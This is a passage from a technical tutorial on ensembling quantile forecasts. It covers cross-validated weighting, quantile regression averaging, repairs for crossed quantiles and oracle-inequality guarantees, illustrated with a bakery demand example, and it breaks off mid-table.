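Larger experiments have found the same optimism, though mostly in classification. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) built ensembles of image classifiers with 200 validation points. All of its ensembling methods lost more accuracy between validation and test data than single models did.

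To limit this, *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* drew a random subset of the validation points at each greedy pick, so that no single point could influence every pick. Purucker and colleagues replaced the greedy search with more thorough searches on 71 classification datasets. These often ranked above greedy selection, but the difference was statistically significant only on the validation data. *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML* (2023) tested a general-purpose numerical optimiser on the same problem and found that it overfitted under one of two performance measures.

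The pinball loss of a blend is a convex function of the weights, so it has no false minima. The linear program already finds the lowest loss possible on the table, and a more thorough search can't improve on it. The remaining limit is how well the table represents new data.

The remedy is an outer round of cross-validation. It holds out each fold in turn, runs the entire procedure on the rest, including the inner folds and the choice of weights, and scores the result on that fold. (The leave-one-day-out check above is a shortcut, because the bakery did not retrain its candidates.) Ten outer folds add ten runs of K(V + 1) fits, or 550 fits for the library of five. Phillips and colleagues recommend entering the weighted ensemble as one more candidate for the discrete selector. The comparison is only fair if the ensemble's loss comes from an outer round, because its loss on the table is never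 higher than the best single candidate's.

When data are too scarce for any of this, equal weights are reasonable. AutoGluon's documentation recommends the simple average when the candidates are about equally accurate, or when there is too little validation data to tell them apart. The rye bread example meets both conditions.

### Folds, duplicates, ties and failures

Cross-validation usually uses between 2 and 20 folds. Phillips and colleagues recommend more folds for smaller datasets, because with 20 folds each model still trains on 95% of the data. They also warn that more folds tend to make the loss estimate noisier, since the training sets overlap more. The 2026 proof by O'Connell and Speiser suggests that this effect is minor. If so, the main drawback of extra folds is computing time. Fakoor and colleagues use five folds. Browell and colleagues used three, and put part of every month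 in each fold so that none covered only one season. Ten folds is a sensible default for a few hundred or a few thousand points, and five when the candidates are slow to train.

Whether a dataset is small depends on the quantile level. For a yes-or-no outcome, Phillips and colleagues cap the effective sample size at five times the number of cases in the rarer class. For continuous outcomes they use n, which seems too high for quantiles in the tails. At τ = 0.95, a sample of 200 days has about ten outcomes above the true quantile, so a rule analogous to the yes-or-no one would give an effective sample size of about 50.

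Near-duplicate candidates make the individual weights unstable. If the bakery added a copy of A to its library, any split of A's 0.6 weight between the two copies would have the same loss. A simplex solver would give all of it to one copy, and which one could depend on the order of the columns. Similar instability appears in Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez's clinical example, which has a yes-or-no outcome, twenty candidates and ten outer folds. Ordinary logistic regression had an average weight of 0.51, but its weight ranged from 0 to 0.75. The penalised version of the same regression averaged 0.11 but reached 0.79 in one fold. Weight probably shifted between the two regressions from fold to fold.

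Swapping the weights of two nearly identical candidates hardly changes the blend's forecast, as long as the two keep agreeing on new data. Such candidates do more harm under equal weights than under fitted ones. For example, equally weighting eight boosted-tree variants and one linear model gives boosted trees eight-ninths of the total weight.

Exact ties between different candidates are rare with the pinball loss because it varies continuously with the forecasts. They are common with classification accuracy, which is based on a count. Ties in pinball loss can still happen in small samples. If the bakery had no record of day 5, A and B would each have a total loss of 5.2. Purucker and colleagues point out that implementations of greedy selection differ in how they break ties. The analyst should fix a rule in advance, such as preferring the candidate that is simpler or takes less computation,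 so that the result does not depend on the order in which the candidates are listed.

A candidate can also fail by crashing in one fold or producing wild forecasts. After a crash, averaging its loss over the remaining folds would be unfair, because the other candidates also had to forecast the fold it missed, which may have been harder. The safest course is to drop the candidate, or to repair it and rerun all the folds. If a candidate runs in every fold but crashes when retrained on all the data, the weights need to be recomputed without it. According to the SuperLearner change log, which lists several fixes for such cases, two of the package's weighting methods still mishandled failed candidates after a 2017 fix.

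Candidates with wild forecasts are easier to deal with, because both the selector and the linear program will normally give them no weight. Gradient descent can take a long time to do the same, so some of AutoGluon's ensembles by default ignore any model whose loss is more than ten times the median loss of all the models.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that a poor candidate does no harm in a library, which is nearly true when data are plentiful. With little data, every extra candidate raises the chance that a bad method looks good by luck. Their advice to consider removing extreme outcomes before the analysis does not apply to high quantiles. The bakery needs its busiest days of the year to estimate its 0.95 quantile, so it should remove them only if they are recording errors.

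### Software

The choice of package matters more for quantiles than for means, because several well-known tools were not designed for the pinball loss. SuperLearner's built-in weighting methods, as Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez list them, minimise squared error or the negative log-likelihood, or maximise the area under the curve. By default, the package would weight quantile candidates by how well they predict the mean, which at τ = 0.8 would favour candidates whose forecasts are too low. To use it for quantiles, an analyst has to supply their own weighting method.

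The newer sl3 lets the user supply the loss function and use any learner as the meta-learner. Susmann and Chambaz used it to build their quantile super learner for independent data. The R package *quantgen*, by Tibshirani and Brooks, is designed for fitting quantile regressions and ensemble weights, and it solves both problems as linear programs. It uses the free solver GLPK by default, but its documentation recommends the commercial solver Gurobi, which is much faster and free for academics.

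The Python package AutoGluon offers greedy selection, simple averages and weights fitted by gradient descent. It is aimed at time series and learns the weights from backtest windows instead of shuffled folds. For a modest number of candidates and one quantile level, an analyst can also solve the linear program above with any general solver once the table exists.

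## How freely the weights may vary

Most quantile forecasts cover several levels, so anyone combining candidates has to decide whether each keeps the same weight at every level. A candidate may be good at the median but poor in the tails, or good on ordinary weekdays but poor before holidays. Letting the weights vary with such differences can lower the loss. But all the weights are estimated from the same out-of-fold predictions, so adding more weights makes them fit more noise.

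### From six weights to 58,806

Let L be the number of quantile levels and q_k(x; τ) the forecast of candidate k at level τ for inputs x. Fakoor and colleagues compare three sets of weights that do not vary with x. The weights are non-negative, and those used for each output quantile sum to one. The last column gives the counts for their experiments, which had six candidates and 99 levels.

| Weights | Forecast at level τ | Number of weights | K = 6, L = 99 |
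|---|---|---|---|
| One per candidate | Σ_k w_k q_k(x; τ) | K | 6 |
| One per candidate and level | Σ_k w_k(τ) q_k(x; τ) | K × L | 594 |
| One per candidate and pair of levels | Σ_k Σ_ν w_k(τ, ν) q_k(x; ν) | K × L × L | 58,806 |

With one weight per candidate, the analyst minimises the pinball loss summed over all levels, so errors in the middle of the distribution affect the weights used in the tails. The jackknife method for composite quantile regression also works this way. With separate weights at each level, the sum splits into L independent problems, each of which is the linear program of the previous section. An analyst who runs the quantile super learner once per level gets separate weights, perhaps without having considered shared ones.

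Weights for pairs of levels let each output quantile draw on every quantile of every candidate. Suppose all the bakery's candidates are overconfident, and demand exceeds each one's 0.9 quantile on two days out of ten. A weighted average of their 0.9 quantiles will usually be too low. Weights for pairs of levels can be placed on the candidates' 0.95 quantiles instead. However, a candidate's forecasts at 0.90 and 0.91 are nearly the same, so the table has many nearly identical columns.

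Some methods fall between the first two rows. In *CRPS Learning* (2021), Berrisch and Ziel choose weights for each level separately but smooth them with splines (curves made of joined polynomial pieces), so that neighbouring levels get similar weights. *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (2023) describes the purpose of this smoothing as reducing noise in the estimated weights.

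The evidence that separate weights help comes partly from economics. In *Quantile combination*, Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024) forecast US GDP growth from several common indicators, weighting them separately at each level by their past pinball loss. Their forecasts beat the usual combinations, especially in the tails. In *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026), a quantile-based model was strong in the left tail and a model of changing volatility helped mainly in the right, a difference that seems to favor separate weights. Fixed weights, the same at every level, still improved on the volatility model by an average of 9% in the left tail and 4% in the right, although they worked less well with one of the predictors. One weight per model can therefore exploit much of such a difference between models, though separate weights might have done better.

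### What averaging quantiles does to a distribution

A single weight per candidate also restricts the shape of the combined forecast. Suppose one candidate forecasts a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, or N(1, 0.25²), and the other forecasts N(3, 0.5²). The quantile of a normal distribution at level τ is its mean plus z_τ standard deviations, where z_τ is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. With equal weights, the average quantile is

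½ (1 + 0.25 z_τ) + ½ (3 + 0.5 z_τ) = 2 + 0.375 z_τ,

and these are the quantiles of N(2, 0.375²). The combined forecast gives most of its probability to values that both candidates consider very unlikely.

Averaging the probabilities instead gives the linear pool, a mixture with two peaks, near 1 and 3. The linear pool is still the usual choice, according to work cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). The mean of the mixture is also 2. Its variance is the average of the two variances, 0.156, plus the variance of the two means, 1, so its standard deviation is about 1.08. Its 80% interval runs from 0.79 to 3.42, compared with 1.52 to 2.48 for the quantile average.

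Whether the mixture or the quantile average is better depends on why the candidates disagree. If one candidate is exactly right and nobody knows which, the mixture describes the situation correctly. The 80% interval of the quantile average would then contain the outcome 2% of the time if the first candidate is right and 15% if the second is. But if both candidates estimate the same distribution and have erred in opposite directions, the true distribution lies somewhere between them and the mixture is far too wide.

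Three general results lie behind this example:

- **Shape.** Quantile averaging preserves the shape of any family of distributions that differ only in position and width, such as the normal family. The quantiles of such a family have the form a_k + b_k G(τ), where G is the same for every member, and a weighted average of these has the same form. Fakoor and colleagues credit Genest with a proof from 1992 that no other method does this, among those that compute each output quantile from the candidates' quantiles at the same level.
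- **Sharpness.** Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance.
- **Tails.** At each level, the density of the quantile average is a weighted harmonic mean of the candidates' densities at their own quantiles, which tends to be small. Fakoor and colleagues proved a consequence for two candidates, one with a thicker upper tail than the other. The mixture's tail is as thick as the thicker one, up to a constant factor. The tail of the quantile average is thinner than that, provided the logarithm of the thicker-tailed density is concave, as it is for a normal distribution.

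The quantile average's lower variance is an advantage only when the candidate forecasts contain enough information to justify it. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested both averages on 49 studies in which experts had given quantiles for uncertain quantities. At the 5% significance level, the test rejected the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 studies and that of the equally weighted probability average in only two. Taylor and Meng note that the linear pool has the opposite problem, because it tends to widen the forecast.

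A method's name does not always show which kind of averaging it uses. He, Cao and colleagues (2022) use a linear pool in *Nonparametric probabilistic load forecasting based on quantile combination in electrical power systems*. They turn each candidate's quantiles into a smooth density and average the densities with one non-negative weight per candidate, choosing the weights that minimise the CRPS.

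Separate weights at each level remove the restriction on shape. If only one of the bakery's candidates allows for a rare rush, it can have a high weight at τ = 0.99 and a low one at the median. A single weight for all levels would either dilute that candidate's upper tail or give its median a high weight too.

### Quantile regression averaging

Quantile regression averaging (QRA) allows more freedom still, because it drops the conditions on the weights. It runs a linear quantile regression of the outcome on the candidates' forecasts p_k(x), separately at each level:

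forecast at level τ = β_0(τ) + Σ_k β_k(τ) p_k(x).

This is the second row of the table with the constraints removed and a constant β_0 added, so it has (K + 1) × L coefficients, or 693 for six candidates and 99 levels. In Nowotarski and Weron's version, the p_k are point forecasts and don't change with the level, so the spread of the combined forecast has to come from the coefficients. Taylor and Bunn (1998), in *Combining forecast quantiles using quantile regression*, had already proposed the same regression with quantile forecasts as inputs. Fakoor and colleagues also apply QRA to quantile forecasts.

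Taylor and Bunn concluded that dropping the constant gives up one of the main attractions of quantile regression. With a constant, a share close to τ of the training outcomes lies below the fit, but without one nothing ensures this. They also showed that a combination with no constant and weights that sum to one can be biased, although these restrictions seem natural if every candidate is already unbiased.

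For example, suppose a bakery's demand is 100 loaves plus an effect of the weather plus an effect of local events, and the two effects are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Candidate A accounts for the weather, and its 0.9 quantile is 100 + weather + 12.8. Candidate B accounts for the events, and its 0.9 quantile is 100 + events + 12.8. Demand stays at or below each of these forecasts on 90% of days, but it stays at or below their plain average on 96.5% of days, because the average includes half of each effect and still adds the full 12.8. With a coefficient of 1 on each candidate and a constant of −125.6, QRA gives 100 + weather + events, which equals demand and can't be produced by coefficients that sum to one.

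Real candidates rarely divide up the information so neatly, and mostly they draw on the same information. QRA then has the problem with near-duplicate columns that Breiman's constraint solved for stacking. According to *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023), QRA did extremely well in a 2014 energy forecasting competition but can run into trouble with more than a few inputs, and its intervals tend to be too narrow. In 2019 Wang and others restored the requirement that the weights be non-negative and sum to one. In 2021 Uniejewski and Weron added a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which lowered the pinball loss significantly but did not fully correct the narrow intervals. A simpler remedy, the quantile regression machine, averages the point forecasts first and uses the average as the only input, which leaves two coefficients per quantile level.

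*Stacking for Probabilistic Short-term Load Forecasting* (Dudek, 2024) combines 16 point forecasts of electricity demand in 35 European countries, using either a linear quantile regression or a quantile forest. Dudek trained each on all earlier hours of the year, and also on only the 20 to 300 cases most similar to the one being forecast. The linear regression made large errors on the small training sets, as one would expect, since a regression with 17 coefficients can pass exactly through 17 of 20 points. The forest was more accurate and less sensitive to the size of the training set, though both did best with all the data.

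### When quantiles cross

Choosing weights separately at each quantile level can cause quantile crossing, where a higher level gets a smaller forecast than a lower one. Suppose candidate A forecasts 10 loaves at level 0.8 and 12 at level 0.9, and candidate B forecasts 14 and 15. If B has the lower cross-validated loss at 0.8 and A has it at 0.9, the discrete selector produces 14 and 12. This would mean that demand is at most 14 with probability 0.8 and at most 12 with probability 0.9, which is impossible. Fitted weights and QRA can also produce crossing, as can linear quantile regression on its own. A weighted average with the same non-negative weights at every level keeps the quantiles in order if each candidate's own quantiles are in order.

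The simplest repair is to sort the forecasts, so that 14 and 12 become 12 and 14. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon studied this in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) under the name of rearrangement. A forecast that is already in order stays as it is, and one that is not can only move closer to the true quantiles, or at least no further away. (An older text of Fakoor and colleagues' preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round, and a later text has it right.)

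Sorting also cannot raise the total pinball loss, whatever the outcome turns out to be. For two levels the proof takes a few lines. The pinball loss of a forecast q for an outcome y can also be written as

τ (y − q) + max(q − y, 0).

Only the first term contains τ. Now let the levels be τ_1 < τ_2 and let the forecasts cross, with a at τ_1, b at τ_2 and a > b. Swapping a and b leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged, so only the first terms matter. The loss before the swap minus the loss after it is

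τ_1(y − a) + τ_2(y − b) − τ_1(y − b) − τ_2(y − a) = (τ_2 − τ_1)(a − b),

which is positive. The gain is the gap between the levels times the size of the crossing, here 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, for every possible y. With more than two levels, a computer can sort the list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, and every such swap lowers the total. Fakoor and colleagues proved the result by going through three positions of y, and all three give this same gain.

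Isotonic projection replaces the forecasts with the closest ordered list in squared distance. A standard algorithm averages neighbours that are out of order until none are left, so 14 and 12 become 13 and 13. The list 10, 14, 12, 13 becomes 10, 13, 13, 13, whereas sorting gives 10, 12, 13, 14. Like sorting, isotonic projection cannot raise the total pinball loss. For two crossed levels, averaging lowers the sum of the τ(y − q) terms by half as much as sorting does, and it cannot raise the sum of the max(q − y, 0) terms, because max(q − y, 0) is convex in q.

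| | Forecast at 0.8 | Forecast at 0.9 | Loss if 13 loaves sell | Loss if 20 loaves sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 14 | 12 | 1.1 | 12.0 |
| Sorted | 12 | 14 | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| Isotonic | 13 | 13 | 0 | 11.9 |

Isotonic projection reduces the loss more than sorting when the outcome lands near the middle of the crossed forecasts, and less when it lands outside them. Fakoor and colleagues also tried a faster repair that starts at the median and moves outwards, raising or lowering each forecast that is out of order to match its neighbour. Unlike the other two, this repair can increase the loss, and it did so on a few of their datasets.

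The analyst can also discourage crossing while fitting the weights. One way is to add constraints that keep the quantiles in order at chosen inputs, and another is to add a penalty to the loss:

λ Σ_x Σ_{τ<τ′} max(0, g(x; τ) − g(x; τ′) + δ),

where g is the combined forecast, λ sets the strength of the penalty and δ is a minimum gap between the quantiles. With δ = 0, the crossed forecast of 14 and 12 costs 2λ. Since a sensible gap is wider between some levels than others, Fakoor and colleagues also tried a δ proportional to the gap between the same two quantiles of the out-of-fold errors. Both approaches tie the levels together again, so the problem no longer splits into L small ones. They also act only at the inputs used in fitting, and a new case can still have crossed quantiles, so sorting remains necessary afterwards.

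In their tests, every repair improved the weighted interval score a little, but the differences were small compared with the gains from better weights. They settled on a fixed penalty followed by sorting. For weights from a linear program, sorting alone is usually enough. Frequent or large crossings are worth checking, though, because they suggest that the weights at neighbouring levels differ by chance, which sorting does not correct.

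### Weights that depend on the inputs

Any of the three sets of weights in the first table can also vary with the inputs. Fakoor and colleagues do this with a neural network. It turns the inputs x into a list of d numbers, h(x), and multiplies the list by a matrix W_τ for each output level, which gives one score for every quantile of every candidate. The weights are

w(x; τ) = softmax(W_τ h(x)),

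where softmax is the exponential formula from the previous section. Gradient descent on the pinball loss of the out-of-fold predictions adjusts the network and the matrices together. With six candidates, 99 levels and d = 64, the matrices alone contain about 3.8 million numbers, so stopping the training early matters a great deal.

On a dataset about concrete, the network with one weight per candidate and level gave more weight to different candidates for different inputs, but for any one input it mostly gave more weight to the same candidates across all levels. With weights for pairs of levels, the output quantiles for a dataset about power drew mainly on the candidates' quantiles at the same level, while those for concrete also drew on many neighbouring levels.

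The conditional super learner is a more modest way to use the inputs. Valdes, Interian and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Super Learner*, divide the inputs into regions and use one candidate in each:

forecast(x) = Σ_k 1{r(x) = k} q_k(x),

where r(x) is a rule that names the candidate for inputs x, and the indicator 1{·} is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. If r always names the same candidate, this is the discrete selector.

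The algorithm finds the rule by turning the problem into classification. Each data point appears K times, once with each candidate's name as its label. If l_k is the out-of-fold loss of candidate k on that point, the copy labelled k gets the weight (l_1 + … + l_K)/(K − 1) − l_k. The total weight of the copies that the rule mislabels then equals the loss of the candidate it picks. In the rye bread example, A lost 3.2 on day 3 and B lost 1.2, so the copy labelled A has a weight of 1.2 and the copy labelled B has a weight of 3.2. A rule that picks A mislabels only the B copy, whose weight of 3.2 is A's loss. With three or more candidates, some weights can be negative. Adding a large enough constant to all the losses of a point makes its weights nonnegative without changing the best rule. Any standard classifier that accepts weights can then fit r.

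The full algorithm then retrains each candidate on its own region, recomputes the losses, refits the rule, and repeats these steps several times. It can get stuck in a poor solution, so Valdes and colleagues run it from several random starts. In an example using New York rents, the rule divided the city into three areas by latitude and longitude, each with its own small decision tree. The three trees explained 68% of the variance in rents, compared with 62% for a single tree and 72% for a forest of 500 larger trees.

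Their experiments all measured explained variance, but the method needs only a loss for each point, so it would also work with the pinball loss. A simple version with at most one split did at least as well as the discrete selector on 77.5% of 84 datasets. The datasets where it won had 3,805 points on average, and those where it lost had 2,368. They conclude that the method needs more than about 2,500 points. The full version was significantly better than linear stacking on 11 of 19 datasets and worse on one, with no clear difference on the other seven. On one of those seven, a single bad run out of ten pulled its average explained variance down to 17%, against 44% for stacking. The library consisted of linear models and shallow trees, which benefit most from dividing up the inputs. Boosted trees already divide up the inputs, so a library that included them would probably gain less.

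### Choosing the structure by cross-validation

In the comparison by Fakoor and colleagues, more flexible weights generally did better, especially on datasets where the inputs explained much of the outcome. That pattern may not hold for a single dataset, but an analyst can compare weight structures on it with an outer round of cross-validation, which Valdes and colleagues call a double super learner. The structures compared might include the discrete selector, equal weights, one weight for each candidate forecast, and a separate weight for each candidate forecast at each quantile level.

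The outer round needs fewer extra fits if it uses the same folds as the inner round. Fakoor and colleagues point out that a candidate trained without folds 3 and 7 can be used both when fold 3 is the outer fold and when fold 7 is. Ten folds have 45 such pairs, so five candidates need 225 extra fits instead of the 550 that ten separate runs would take. The fits that leave out a single fold already exist from the main run. Comparing more weight structures requires no new candidate fits, so it adds only the time to solve for the weights.

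*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that the performance of combination methods varied greatly between datasets, and proposes adding a layer that can either pick one method or weight them all. For time series, AutoGluon lets users choose whether weights vary by model, by model and quantile level, or by model, quantile level and forecast horizon.

The outer comparison is also noisy in the tails. In 200 days of sales, only about ten outcomes fall above the 0.95 quantile, and they would be needed both to fit the separate weights at that level and to test whether those weights helped. For a dataset of that size, one weight per candidate is safer unless separate weights do much better in the outer comparison.

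## What the oracle inequality guarantees

Every method so far picks a candidate, a set of weights or a weight structure by its held-out loss. Held-out loss is only an estimate of the true risk, so some picks will be wrong. An oracle inequality bounds how much the chosen candidate's risk can exceed the oracle's. For independent data, the basic argument is short and shows how many held-out points a useful guarantee needs.

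### A proof for one split

Suppose the analyst trains K candidates on one part of the data and scores them on n1 held-out points. Let R_k be the risk of candidate k as trained, and H_k its average loss on those points. The proof requires the loss to lie between 0 and some limit B. If outcomes and forecasts both lie between −1 and 1, the pinball loss at τ = 0.9 is at most 0.9 × 2, so B = 1.8.

1. The trained candidates do not depend on the held-out points, so H_k is an average of n1 independent losses, each with mean R_k. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, H_k differs from R_k by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2 n1 t² / B²).
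2. The probability that this happens to at least one of the K candidates is at most K times as large. This step is the union bound.
3. If it happens to none of them, then R_chosen ≤ H_chosen + t ≤ H_best + t ≤ R_best + 2t. The middle inequality holds because the chosen candidate has the lowest held-out loss.

Setting the probability in step 2 to 0.05 and solving for t gives, with natural logarithms,

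2t = 2B √( log(2K / 0.05) / (2 n1) ).

With K = 20 and n1 = 1,000, there is a 95% probability that the risk of the chosen candidate is within 0.21 of the lowest risk in the library.

If the bakery's uniform demand, which runs from 50 to 150 loaves, is rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, one unit is 50 loaves and 0.21 is an average loss of 10.4 loaves. The correct forecast of 140 had an average loss of 4.5, and a forecast of 100 had 12.5. If the library held both, the guarantee would not rule out choosing 100, even after a thousand held-out days. It would rule out the method that memorised the records, whose loss was 16.7. In practice, a thousand days are easily enough to tell 100 from 140, since the gap between their losses is more than 16 times its standard error. The guarantee covers the worst case over all distributions on the range, and for most of them choosing well is much easier.

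The number of candidates, K, has little effect on the bound because it enters through a logarithm. Raising K from 20 to 2,000 increases the bound from 0.21 to 0.27. The number of held-out points matters more, but halving the bound takes four times as many.

Most published oracle inequalities limit the average cost instead of the cost with 95% probability, and the simple argument has a version for that too. Rearranging step 3,

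R_chosen − R_best ≤ max_k (R_k − H_k) + (H_best − R_best).

The last bracket has expected value zero, and the expected value of the maximum is at most B √(log K / (2 n1)). In the example, this bound is 0.070, or 3.5 loaves.

With V folds, the same reasoning applies to each fold, and n1 is the size of one fold. The oracle now depends on all the data, because every point helps to train some of the models, so the last bracket no longer averages exactly zero. Bounding it like the first one at most doubles the result, to 0.14 for 5,000 points in five folds. Testing five times as many points doesn't improve the bound, because the argument bounds the error in each fold separately and then averages the bounds. The argument is also useless for leave-one-out, where n1 = 1, which helps to explain why the theorems exclude it.

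Like most of the theory, this proof covers the models trained in the folds but not the final model retrained on all the data.

### Bernstein numbers and the general inequality

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss, which wastes information. At the bakery's true quantile the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05, although it could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 1.8. The inequality of van der Vaart and colleagues also uses the size of typical losses, through a pair of Bernstein numbers. For a function f of the data, these are any M and v for which

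M² E[ exp(|f|/M) − 1 − |f|/M ] ≤ v/2.

Expanding the exponential turns the left side into E[f²]/2 + E|f|³/(6M) plus smaller terms. So v is a little more than the mean square of f, and M limits how heavy the tails of f can be. If |f| never exceeds M, v = 1.5 E[f²] is always large enough. Some unbounded losses also have Bernstein numbers, provided that extreme values are exponentially rare.

The inequality holds for any δ > 0 and any p between 1 and 2. In the form that Susmann and Chambaz restate, the expected risk of the chosen candidate is at most

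(1 + 2δ) × (expected risk of the oracle) + 16(1 + δ) log(1 + K) × S,

where S is the largest value, over all predictors the candidates could produce, of

M/n1 + ( v / (n1 R^(2−p)) )^(1/p) × ( (1 + δ)/δ )^(2/p − 1).

Here R is the risk of the predictor, and M and v are the Bernstein numbers of its loss. Both δ and p are free parameters of the proof, not settings of the method, so anyone using the bound may choose the values that make it smallest.

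For the pinball loss, Susmann and Chambaz take M = max(τ, 1 − τ)(c + C), where forecasts lie between −c and c and outcomes between −C and C. With both limits equal to 1 and τ = 0.9, M is again 1.8. For v they use a property of any loss that lies between 0 and M, which is that its square is at most M times the loss itself. The mean square is then at most M R, which gives v = 1.5 M R. Setting p = 1 makes the risk cancel, and the second part of the bound, the remainder, becomes

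16(1 + δ) log(1 + K) × M × [1 + 1.5(1 + δ)/δ] / n1.

With K = 20, n1 = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the extra term is 17.6 × 3.04 × 1.8 × 17.5 / 1,000 = 1.69. If the oracle is the bakery's correct forecast, with a risk of 0.09, the whole bound is 1.2 × 0.09 + 1.69 = 1.80. The loss can never exceed 1.8, so any forecast would meet this bound. A better choice of δ lowers the extra term to 0.81, which is still more than ten times the 0.070 from the simple proof.

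The trouble comes partly from the constant 16 and partly from bounding the mean square by M R, which is fifteen times larger in this example (0.162 against 0.0108). The main cause is that 1 + 2δ multiplies the oracle's whole risk, including the noise that no forecast can remove. A small δ limits what this factor adds to the bound but inflates the remainder. For a fixed amount of noise, the sum of that addition and the remainder at the best δ shrinks no faster than 1/√n1, the same rate as in the simple proof.

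### The log(n)/√n rate and its assumptions

Susmann and Chambaz turn the inequality into a rate by letting δ shrink as the sample grows. They follow the steps that Wu and Benkeser (2022) used for the Huber loss in *A Huber loss-based super learner with applications to healthcare expenditures*.

1. Set p = 2. The factor with δ in S then has exponent zero and disappears, leaving M/n1 + √(v/n1). Since R is at most M, v is at most 1.5 M², and the square root is at most 1.22 M/√n1.
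2. Set δ = 1/√n. The term 2δ × (risk of the oracle) is then at most 2M/√n.
3. With V folds, n1 = n/V, so both M/n1 and 1.22 M/√n1 shrink at least as fast as 1/√n.
4. If K grows no faster than some power of n, say n^a, then log(1 + K) grows like a log n.

The largest remaining term is of order log(n)/√n. Subtracting the risk of the true quantile from both sides gives the main theorem for independent data. The expected excess risk of the chosen candidate is at most that of the oracle plus a term of this order.

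The theorem has these assumptions:

- The data points are independent draws from one distribution.
- Outcomes lie between −C and C for some C, which the analyst does not need to know, and so do all the candidates' forecasts.
- The true quantile is unique for almost every value of the inputs.
- The number of candidates grows at most polynomially with n.

The oracle inequality requires no assumptions about how good the candidates are, how they work internally, or how the outcomes are distributed within their range.

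An analyst who knows the range of the outcome can easily satisfy the limit on forecasts by replacing any forecast outside the range with the nearest end of the range. This never increases the pinball loss. For example, a linear quantile regression can forecast negative sales for an unusual day, and the analyst can replace that forecast with zero. Unbounded outcomes are harder to handle. For unbounded losses, van der Vaart and colleagues extend their bounds to a penalised form of cross-validation.

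For a bounded loss, the log(n)/√n rate is slightly worse than the one from the simple proof. Hoeffding's argument with n^a candidates gives an error of order √(log n / n), which is smaller by a factor of √(log n), about 3 at n = 10,000. The more complicated inequality is worth using only if it can give a faster rate than 1/√n, which requires one more assumption for the pinball loss.

### How many outcomes fall near the quantile

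The assumption is the earlier condition that enough outcomes fall near the quantile on both sides, which keeps a forecast with a low excess risk close to the true quantile. As explained at the start, the excess risk of a forecast q is the integral of F(z) − τ from the true quantile q\* to q. Suppose that the density of the outcome is at least b near q\*. Then F(z) − τ is at least b(z − q\*) just above the quantile, and a forecast at distance d above has an excess risk of at least b d²/2. The same holds below. Solving for d gives

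d ≤ √(2 × excess risk / b).

The bakery's rescaled demand has a density of 0.5, so the bound is 2√(excess risk), and here it is exact. An excess risk of 0.01, or half a loaf, corresponds to a distance of 0.2, or ten loaves. Because of the square root, halving the distance requires cutting the excess risk to a quarter. The bound is also looser where the density is lower. A normal distribution's density at the 0.99 quantile is about a fifteenth of its density at the median, so the same small excess risk allows a forecast to be almost four times as far from the true quantile.

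Steinwart and Christmann state the condition more generally. A quantile has type κ if, for all s up to some α, the probability of an outcome within a distance s of the quantile is at least b s^(κ−1) on each side. (They write q instead of κ, but q stands for a forecast here.) Type 2 is the case above. A density that falls linearly to zero at the quantile gives type 3. Type 1 describes a quantile that the outcome equals with positive probability. Suppose the bakery sells no gingerbread on 30% of days, so the 0.2 quantile of gingerbread sales is zero. F jumps to 0.3 there, and a forecast of d has an excess risk of at least 0.1 d.

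In general, the distance is at most a constant times the excess risk to the power 1/κ, so a low excess risk bounds the distance most tightly for type 1 and less tightly as κ rises. The constant can be larger than necessary. For type 2 it is 2/√(bα), and in the bakery's case α is only 0.2 because the 0.9 quantile is 0.2 from the top of the range. The theorem then gives a bound of 6.3√(excess risk), about three times the true distance.

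With inputs, b and α can vary with x. Steinwart and Christmann require that b α^(κ−1) not be close to zero too often, meaning that its reciprocal has a finite moment of some order m, but b and α need not stay above a fixed level everywhere. If m is low, the guarantee covers a weaker average of the distance.

### Faster rates

The same condition makes the comparison between good candidates less noisy. Changing a forecast by d changes its pinball loss by at most max(τ, 1 − τ) × d, whatever the outcome. At τ = 0.9, if a forecast is d away from the true quantile, the squared difference between their losses is at most 0.81 d². With a density of at least b, this is at most (1.62/b) × the excess risk. A candidate nearly as good as the true quantile therefore has nearly the same loss every day, and the held-out data give a precise estimate of the small remaining difference.

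Suppose a candidate has excess risk e. Under the condition, the noise in the difference between its held-out loss and that of the true quantile is about a constant times √(e/n1). This noise is likely to hide the excess risk only if it is at least as large as e, which requires e to be of order 1/n1 or smaller. Without the condition, the noise may be of order 1/√n1 even for a good candidate, so a candidate with excess risk of that order may be selected by luck.

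Steinwart and Christmann prove more generally that the mean squared difference in loss is at most a constant times e^ϑ, with ϑ = min(2/κ, m/(m + 1)). By the same reasoning, the extra loss from selection is of order n1^(−1/(2 − ϑ)), apart from logarithms. If m is unlimited, type 2 gives 1/n1 and type 3 gives n1^(−3/4). If the reciprocal has only a finite mean (m = 1), type 2 gives n1^(−2/3). As ϑ falls to zero, the rate approaches 1/√n1.

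To get a formal bound, one can apply the inequality of van der Vaart and colleagues to the difference between each candidate's loss and that of the true quantile. This subtracts the same amount from every candidate, so the selector's choice stays the same. With ϑ = 1 and p = 1 the excess risk cancels inside S, and the result has the form

E[excess risk of the chosen candidate] ≤ (1 + 2δ) E[excess risk of the oracle] + C(δ) log(1 + K) / n1.

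The factor 1 + 2δ no longer multiplies the noise, so δ can stay fixed while the remainder shrinks like 1/n1.

The table gives each argument's upper bound on the extra expected loss for the bakery's uniform demand, when there are 20 candidates and one of them is the correct forecast. Each entry uses the δ that makes the bound smallest.

| Held-out points | Simple proof | General inequality, whole loss | General inequality, excess loss |
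|---|---|---|---|
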